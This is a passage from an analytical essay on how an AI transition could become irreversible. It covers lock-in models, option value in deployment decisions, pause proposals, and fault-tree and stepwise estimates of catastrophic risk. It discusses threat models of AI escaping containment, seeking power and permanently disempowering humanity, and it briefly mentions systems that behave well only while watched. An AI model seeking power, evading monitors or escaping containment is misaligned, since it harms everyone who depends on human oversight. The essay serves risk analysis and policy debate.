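Lock-in here means that the outcome is costly to undo, and the cost keeps growing. When A leads by 100 buyers, a government would need to offer more than 96.5 points to win over someone who prefers B. Arthur warned that small subsidies for the losing technology would achieve nothing and that large ones could drive out the winner.

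The standard real-world examples show that this kind of lock-in can end. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, names the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder. QWERTY is still in use (economists dispute whether the alternatives were much better), but VHS disappeared once people could buy films on disc. Arthur also used the example of which side of the road people drive on. Persuading individual drivers to switch would be useless, but Sweden's government moved the whole country from the left to the right on one morning in 1967. The buyers in Arthur's model cannot do this because they choose without coordinating. An early lead in AI could therefore become very hard to reverse, but it would become permanent only if something could also defeat coordinated action.

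### Absorbing states

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. A lead of four is absorbing in Arthur's model. Suppose the world has a 2 percent chance each year of entering some bad state. If the state is absorbing, the chance of having entered it within 50 years is 64 percent. If the world also has a 10 percent chance each year of getting out again, the chance of being in the bad state settles near 17 percent, which is 2 ÷ (2 + 10). The table adds two cases in between:

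| Yearly chance of getting out | Average stay | Chance of being in the state after 50 years | After 200 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | For ever | 64 percent | 98 percent | 100 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 62 percent | 94 percent | 95 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 52 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 17 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent |

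A few decades of stability would be poor evidence of permanence, because over 50 years a state that lasts forever is almost impossible to distinguish from one that lasts a thousand years on average. Anyone who claims that an AI transition could be permanent needs to explain why the chance of leaving the resulting state would be zero, or would keep falling towards zero.

### Preserving and enforcing fixed goals

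Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of this kind. They argue that AGI, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution would depend on three abilities:

- **Copying.** A written constitution cannot answer questions that its authors never considered. An institution could instead store an AI system that understands its goals in detail, start it up whenever a hard case arises, and ask for a ruling. With copies in many places, no local disaster could destroy them all.
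- **Error correction.** Suppose every copy of a stored bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping each year, and the institution checks the copies yearly and restores them to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With fifteen, the chance of a single wrong majority for that bit in a million years is below one in a million, as long as the copies fail independently.
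- **Enforcement.** AI systems loyal to the goals could run the army, the police and the administration, so no soldier could refuse an order or join a coup. They could also prevent anyone from building a rival power. In the extreme case, one AI system could watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain.

Storage is the strongest part of the argument because engineers already know how to do it. Drift is a harder problem, because an AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its values even if the stored original remains unchanged. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and having fresh copies of the original supervise the experienced ones. For difficult questions, several copies could hear the arguments in different orders and then vote. If a certain idea kept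 changing their judgement, the institution could forbid anyone to study it or, at the extreme, stop philosophy and technology altogether.

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals in the first place. Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would face an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and it could use slow, expensive methods to check them. But it could use such methods only if it had no serious rival. An institution that kept resetting its best researchers, or closed whole fields of study, would fall behind a competitor that did neither. Competition and drift therefore make each other worse, because safeguards against drift make an institution less competitive. The argument is strongest for a single world power, or for a few powers that use AI to enforce a treaty between them.

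The obvious objection to permanence is that past regimes have fallen. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish invaded. Finnveden and colleagues answer that past states fell because of foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology or revolt, and that AGI could remove all of these causes. This is a good answer to simple extrapolation from the past, but a regime that eliminated three of the four causes could still fall to the last, or to something nobody had listed. Removing a single cause may also achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

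They put at least a 20 percent probability on trillion-year stability being feasible, and think it more likely than not unless alien civilisations interfere. They are estimating what an institution could do if it tried, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would try.

### Concentrated power and space settlement

MacAskill argues that someone would probably try to make their beliefs permanent, as rulers have often tried to do. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. AI could also give rulers selfish reasons to try, because medical progress might let them live indefinitely and enjoy their power for as long as they kept it.

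An intelligence explosion could concentrate power because a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up. If AI ability doubles every six months, a country that is six months ahead has twice the ability of its rival. If the doubling time falls to one month and the lead stays the same, the country has 64 times as much. A ruler with that advantage could stay in power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity".

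Whether that process leads to permanence depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. Suppose the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first 10 years, 10 percent in the next 20, and 10 percent in each later period, with each period twice as long as the last. It has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has an 81 percent chance of never falling. Growing security can quite easily produce extremely long rule, but permanent rule requires the risk per period to keep shrinking even as the periods get longer.

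Power could also become permanent without a single ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely, and the first division of space would shape everything afterwards. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

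This mechanism is the most speculative. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways round them. He expects defenders to keep their advantage once no major technologies are left to invent, but nobody knows which side the final technologies would favour. A few hours of the Sun's output is also an enormous amount of energy for a civilisation that captures only a tiny fraction of it.

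The historical evidence of motive is stronger but mixed. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long run, because some of their values have survived in the Constitution for 250 years. But they also included a procedure for amending it, which later generations used to abolish slavery, a practice the original text had protected. People who want their values to last often leave room for correction. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could never change. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case.

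Overall, MacAskill judges that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-term future could be. He attributes most of this to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is one philosopher's opinion, and there is not yet any way to check it.

### Losing influence gradually

Permanence might not need anyone to want it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup, a plot by AI systems or any sudden jump in ability. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions have always needed people in order to function:

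- Companies need workers, who are also their customers. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.
- Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Those that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to give them less say.
- Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers usually disappears with them.

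AI could remove each of these needs. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept humans in its army or civil service might fall behind its rivals. Some remedies would only replace one problem with another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they wanted, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

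The transition would be hard to undo at first and get steadily harder, because people would lose the means of undoing it. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the strikers. Iran's oil-funded monarchy fell in 1979 after oil workers stopped work and the army declared itself neutral. If the oil fields and the army had been automated, there would have been no strike and no declaration of neutrality. People might also get little warning. In one path that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise while AI does part of the work, then collapse before it does all of it, so people could feel better off until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

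Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this account includes feedback loops that make the problem worse but omits those that would slow it down. People organise when technology threatens them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier generations. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

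The account does overlook resistance, but Jedlička's examples only partly support this objection. The machine-breakers' direct effect was short-lived, as he acknowledges, and the screenwriters had power because studios still needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see. Differences between countries are a more serious problem for the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent. One large country that kept people in charge and still prospered would give others an example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to eliminate such countries, but they have no measurement of how large a disadvantage human control would be. Many countries might accept a loss of 2 percent of national income, but few could accept a loss of 50 percent.

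### Opinions that people and AI reinforce in each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a narrower mechanism that researchers can partly test. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues describe this loop with a mathematical model in which many users and one language model try to estimate an unknown number:

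1. In every round, each user measures the number, with some random error.
2. The users tell the language model what they believe. It combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone.
3. Each user treats this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of the user's own earlier belief.
4. The users become more confident than their measurements justify. The language model learns this confidence from them and passes it on in the next round.

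The outcome depends on the product of three quantities: the number of users, the language model's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the model. Trust is the weight given to another's belief, and it equals 1 when that belief counts as much as one's own. When the product is above 1, the group settles on a false answer and stays there, even though accurate measurements keep arriving. Confidence from double-counted evidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. At a product of 0.9 the group approached the truth, and at 1.1 it settled on a false value every time.

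The false belief is permanent only if trust never changes. If users became more sceptical and the product fell to 0.9, the equations imply that the inflated confidence would shrink again and new measurements would gradually correct the belief. (Large groups do not automatically exceed the threshold either, because people give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows.)

A second experiment, by Qiu and colleagues, used 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI language model, in place of people. The copies were given a range of opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority" that they believed to be an expert but that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, their views converged near one end of the scale. The copies received no outside evidence, and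 a small language model told to trust an authority may be far more compliant than a person.

For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, picked out those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. The results were mixed:

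- Among conversations with GPT-4, variety fell over time. Among those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose.
- After each of the three model updates they could test, the trend in variety turned downwards. For one of the updates, this result did not hold up well under other measures of variety.
- When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for other differences, all six measures showed less variety after updates. Only two of these effects were statistically significant.

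Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say that they do not know why variety fell after the updates. Users might have brought different tasks to the new models. Less varied conversation is also very different from a fixed false belief, and one year of data cannot show that anything is permanent. The study gives a reason to worry about the loop and a good way to look for it, but the case for lock-in still rests on the mathematical model. A company could test for the loop much better by randomly assigning some users a model trained on recent conversations and others a model that was not.

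### What speed adds

None of these mechanisms requires a fast takeoff. Kulveit and colleagues assume steady progress, Finnveden and colleagues assume only human-level AI, and the opinion loop could occur with today's chatbots. Evidence that AI research will not accelerate much would therefore be only limited reassurance that a transition would not become permanent.

The main effect of speed is to leave people less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose a parliament needs three years to recognise a problem and pass a law, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of working. A thirty-year transition allows ten attempts, with an 89 percent chance that at least one works, while a three-year transition allows only one attempt, with a 20 percent chance. The same applies outside politics. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people learned slowly and painfully to deal with spam and online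 radicalisation, and AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people can learn to recognise them.

A fast transition also gives leaders a reason to entrench themselves. If decades of wars, inventions and political upheavals happened within a few years, a government might need new surveillance and automated security to survive them. Finnveden and colleagues note that once the government had paid for these systems, making them last much longer might cost little more. Emergency measures could then lead to lock-in even if nobody had intended to keep them.

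But a slow transition leaves people exposed to risk for longer. A 2 percent yearly chance of entering an absorbing state adds up to 64 percent over fifty years, but only about 10 percent over five. A five-year transition would have to be about nine times as dangerous per year to match the fifty-year risk. It might well be, given how little time people would have to react. Slowing down helps if it lowers the yearly danger enough to offset the additional years, which depends largely on whether people use the time to fix problems while they still can.

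## How irreversibility changes the decision to act or wait

Slowing an AI transition helps only if people use the extra time well, for example by finding out whether the next step is safe. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to value that time. If people cannot undo an action but will know more about its consequences later, waiting has a value that ordinary expected-value calculations leave out. Economists call this option value, because waiting keeps the choice open.

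### A worked decision

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result for a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now or preserve for the moment. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land can still choose either use after learning which is worth more.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose that deploying it is worth 100 to the world if it is safe and −400 if it is not, and that there is a 15 percent chance that it is not. Waiting for one period delays the benefits, so a safe deployment is then worth only 90. The developer has these possibilities:

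1. **Deploy now.** This is worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400 = 25.
2. **Wait, learn nothing and deploy.** This is worth 0.85 × 90 − 0.15 × 400 = 16.5.
3. **Wait, learn the truth and deploy only if the system is safe.** This is worth 0.85 × 90 = 76.5.

An ordinary calculation compares 25 with 16.5 and favors deploying now. The mistake is assuming that the developer will make the later decision with only today's knowledge. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had calculated this way. The option value is 76.5 − 16.5 = 60, which is the expected loss from an unsafe deployment that the developer can avoid by using what it learns. The option value can never be negative, because the developer can ignore useless information. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since these figures are plain averages.

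This result depends on the mistake being irreversible. If the developer could undo a mistake for a loss of 20, deploying now would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 20 = 82, which beats waiting. Deploying now is still better as long as the loss from a mistake is less than about 57. Most cases fall between an easily undone mistake and a permanent one. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests considering both whether the effects would fade by themselves and whether people could reverse them if they tried.

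Option value does not always justify delaying an irreversible act. With the original numbers, deploying now is better if the chance of an unsafe system is below 2.4 percent, or if waiting would destroy more than about 70 percent of the benefits.

### When waiting is worth less

Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Because the possible loss is so large, the test does not have to be very good. If it passes every safe system, it has to catch only about one unsafe system in seven for waiting to be better than deploying now. But some dangers may show up only in use, for example once millions of people depend on a system. In that case, a delay without research would achieve nothing, and the developer would learn more from a small trial it can stop.

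A rival may also deploy in the meantime. Suppose the rival is more reckless, its system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and deploying before it would keep that system off the market. The rival's deployment would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 to the world. Waiting is then worse than deploying now if the rival has more than about a 41 percent chance of deploying first.

This argument is popular with AI companies, but it depends heavily on the assumption that deploying first stops the rival. A launch could just as easily make competitors hurry. Any developer can also make the same argument. If two developers each consider the other reckless, both may deploy at a value of 25 when they could have agreed to wait for 76.5. An agreement would solve this problem if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

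Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. About 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could cure the major diseases, a year's delay would lead to deaths that could have been prevented.

### The case for speed

Charles Jones, whose equation for research underlies the takeoff models, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should keep using AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

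Whether to continue depends on how much people value staying alive compared with being richer. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. For them, a 1 percent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain, so they should continue. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then offsets the entire 10 percent gain.

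How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra income loses its value. Every doubling of income is worth the same when γ = 1, but each is worth less than the one before when γ is higher.

| γ | Years before stopping | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| 1.4 | 9.6 | 2.6 times | 9 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4 percent |
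| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2 percent |

The row for 1.4 applies Jones's rule to the value in the 2023 US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis, as cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). People who fully agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to stop after two years or forty.

The case for speed becomes much stronger if AI also prolongs life, because people then weigh lives against lives. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but would live another 80 with advanced AI, could accept a one-off 50 percent risk of death and still expect the same number of years. Jones found that gains of this kind greatly raise the risk worth taking. (The comparison counts only people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept much less risk.)

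This simple version of the model leaves out option value because it holds the yearly risk constant and assumes nobody learns how to reduce it. If a few years of safety research cut the risk from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent, people could use AI for far longer before the danger outweighed the growth, so a delay could increase both growth and safety.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, so countries would probably handle the most dangerous AI systems more carefully if they had collected more of AI's wealth before those systems arrived. This is a reason to use safe applications quickly while holding back dangerous ones, but a developer can do this only if it can tell them apart.

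### Decisions that cannot wait

A reason to delay deploying an AI system may also be a reason to regulate it sooner. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Cities could have planned around the first few cars at little cost, but nobody foresaw the smog and sprawl, and by the time people saw them, whole suburbs depended on driving.

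The Collingridge dilemma limits option value because the information may arrive only after the option is gone. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct, rather than trying to forecast better, so that mistakes do less harm when they come to light. In the worked example, this means making the −400 loss smaller when nobody can do much about the 15 percent probability.

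A fast transition makes the dilemma worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of the last hundred years compressed into ten. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed a 24-hour deadline would have led the United States to take a much riskier course.

One tempting answer is to leave most problems to superintelligent advisers, once they exist and are trustworthy. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is right for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense, for example, if AI will soon do it far better. But some opportunities will close before the advice is available:

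- **Precedents.** Countries are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with hardly any change, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by around 2027.
- **Slow preparations.** Negotiating a treaty or training officials takes years, and better AI would not necessarily shorten that much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office.
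- **Ignorance about who will win.** The US and China could agree now that whichever of them reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to sign.

Some dangers would also arise before superintelligent AI was available to help. A group of people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government or a company, and would then control the more powerful systems that might have stopped them.

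The argument about ignorance is the strongest of these, because no amount of later intelligence can restore ignorance once it is lost. It is also the hardest to act on, since a promise to share power means little unless it can be enforced after the race is over. The argument about slow preparations is easier to act on. If a safeguard takes three years to build and might be needed in two, waiting for proof that it is needed means not having it in time.

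Several groups now recommend that governments prepare options in advance. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) describes "radical optionality", a proposal from researchers with the Institute for Law & AI that governments build the tools they might need in a crisis without yet deciding whether to use them. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States on similar grounds. It includes technology for verifying agreements, better information on foreign and domestic AI, and emergency plans. Option value supports such spending, but a government could call almost any programme an option. The options worth funding are those that take a long time to build and would help in several scenarios.

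### Preparing to pause

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published on 28 September, applies this reasoning to AI research itself. Its more than 20 signatories include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. The white paper takes seriously the possibility that there will be no intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs could each prevent one.

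On diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

The evidence on the other obstacles is thinner. The evidence on compute is mixed, and there is no direct evidence on how much training time would hold back an explosion. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, so AI would have to learn from data it generates itself. Nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation, though in a theoretical model, automating other tasks fast enough could make up for them.

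Chan and colleagues consider it a serious enough possibility that superhuman AI would greatly speed up technology that it is worth preparing for. They cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, however, because physical experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

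One set of proposals would first give governments more information about AI research. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast efficiency improves, and how they divide their research spending. Independent auditors might work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Second, governments would develop ways to slow or stop automated research, including limits on how much AI capabilities may rise in a given period, tools for pausing particular workloads in data centres, and methods of verifying agreements between rivals.

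These requests fit the theory of option value well. Visibility would let people learn something by waiting, and a means of pausing would let them act on it. Neither requires a government to decide today that an explosion is coming. Some of the first steps are also cheap. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so that it can advise officials and AI companies directly.

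But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to pause research could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. The white paper also leaves open what evidence should lead to a pause. Without an agreed trigger, officials might argue about the evidence until it was too late to use the tools they had built.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would agree on a level of ability that none would exceed until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model with a perplexity of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely fragments.

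Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training so that models cannot memorise it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of about 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. The loss is useful partly because a company can measure it before the later stages of training, while the model is still unfinished.

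OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November by calling for agreed limits on superintelligence, which companies could raise step by step as they added safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position.

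Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures but raised two problems. First, each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at one company is not equivalent to 0.76 at another. Second, perplexity describes only pretraining. If an agreement capped that stage alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous.

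Kaplan's figures support the second objection. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals. The objection is weaker against Pachocki's own proposal. C-Level Folha's *Cientista da OpenAI propõe limitar uso de IA no setor* (2026) reports that he proposed basing the limits on perplexity together with other measurements. A limit that also covered the finished model's abilities would account for much of the difference that loss misses.

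The differences between private tests look easier to resolve. An outside evaluator could keep one secret collection of code and test every company's models on it. Kaplan's reply mentions evaluators who work inside AI companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief. That omission is serious because an agreement is supposed to remove the fear that a rival will go ahead, and a limit that each company measures for itself doesn't do that.

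In principle, the proposal suits an irreversible decision, because the wait would end when people knew enough rather than on a fixed date. The pause in *AI 2040* works in a similar way. But if the monitoring could not distinguish a safe system from one that only behaved well while watched, companies would reach the milestone without learning whether their systems were safe. And if nobody could reach the milestone, the temporary limit would become permanent.

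### Resilience instead of drastic measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing such limits on the risk of catastrophe. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because they are personal judgements that look like measurements, with no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they add that restricting who may build powerful AI would have definite drawbacks and could increase the danger, because a few companies or governments would control the technology and a failure at any of them would affect everyone.

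Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Measures that build resilience include stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and competition between developers. Most of these would help whether or not AI became superhuman. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice failures and correct them.

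The main weakness of resilience is that a society has to survive the first failure to learn from it. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI may speed up attacks more than defences. It could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Many defences would therefore have to exist before the threat did. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with building them early. The dispute is over whether defences are enough, which depends largely on how fast the transition happens. In a thirty-year transition, most mistakes would resemble the one in the worked example that cost only 20 to undo.

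Another reply is that any decision to act or wait implies a probability, even if nobody states it. In the example, a developer who deploys now is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 2.4 percent. A government making that decision needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below 2.4 percent, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the level of risk that justifies waiting depends on the size of the imagined loss. If the loss is 40,000 instead of 400, waiting is better at any risk above 0.025 percent, and no forecaster can tell 0.02 percent from 0.03. A terrible enough outcome would then justify almost any restriction on almost no evidence. This objection is strong against burdensome and permanent measures, but much weaker against measures that impose little burden or that a government can easily reverse, since a mistaken estimate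 would do little harm.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several *AI 2027* authors. They all supported transparency and auditing, and agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The two camps still disagree about enforced limits on AI capabilities, where a wrong decision in either direction could do great harm and the size of the risk matters most.

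## How scenarios become estimates of catastrophic risk

People who disagree about limits on AI often disagree mainly about the chance of catastrophe. To estimate that chance, an analyst divides an AI transition scenario into events that either happen or don't. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* has four: a company automates its research, its newest system turns out to be misaligned, the company continues anyway, and humanity does not survive. Each event needs a deadline and a definition clear enough for two people to agree afterwards on whether it happened. For each event after the first, the analyst also assumes that the earlier ones have happened, because whether the company continues matters only if its system is misaligned.

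Multiplying the four answers gives the probability of one route to disaster. The total risk covers every route, so some analysts start from the disaster and work backwards.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways an accident could happen, and engineers use it to analyse the safety of nuclear power plants. The accident, called the top event, is at the top, with its possible causes below it and their causes below them. Gates show how the causes combine. An AND gate means that all of them must occur, so their probabilities multiply. An OR gate means that any one is enough, so the probability is 1 minus the chance that none occurs. With two independent causes at 50 percent each, an AND gate gives 25 percent and an OR gate gives 75 percent.

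Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold together:

- AI that improves itself can reach superintelligence.
- People build an AI capable of this.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains power over humanity.
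- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

An AND gate joins all six, so ruling out any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Lower down, OR gates join alternatives, any one of which is enough. People could build the AI by matching human intelligence in general, by making an AI that specializes in AI research, or by copying a human brain in software, so blocking one route leaves the others open. The AI's goals could be unsafe because nobody tries to make them safe, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. If each of these five had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41 percent.

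Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. They were also unsure of some of the gates, which can matter more than the numbers. For example, developers could take one set of safety measures before launching the AI and another during takeoff, each with a 30 percent chance of failing. If either set is enough to keep the AI safe, the risk is the chance that both fail, which is 9 percent. If both sets are needed, the risk is the chance that at least one fails, which is 51 percent. An analyst who considers the two structures equally likely would estimate the risk at 30 percent.

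The description of containment has a similar problem, which Barrett and Baum do not point out. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the superintelligence escapes its confinement, then restate this as requiring both. Only the second version makes sense, because a superintelligence that stays confined has no power over anyone. If each failure independently has a 50 percent chance, the probability that containment fails is 75 percent under the first version and 25 percent under the second.

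### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

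| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent | 21 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
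| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Before that revision, when he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

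The first step has changed most since then, because many forecasters now expect such systems well before 2070. Raising its probability from 65 to 95 percent lifts the total only to 7.5 percent. But an earlier date also affects later steps. When Carlsmith gave the third step 40 percent, he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on safety. Someone who expects these systems within ten years has less reason for that optimism. Raising the third step to 60 percent as well brings the total to 11 percent.

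Dividing an argument into more steps can also lower the final estimate. Many people hesitate to call anything about the future more than 90 percent likely. If they give each step at most 90 percent, the total can't exceed 53 percent with six steps or 12 percent with twenty, however strong the evidence. Carlsmith tested for this by merging his argument into three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gave about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation because he already knew the first estimate. But merging steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

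### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. But people find it hard to imagine that they have, and give estimates closer to what they believe today.

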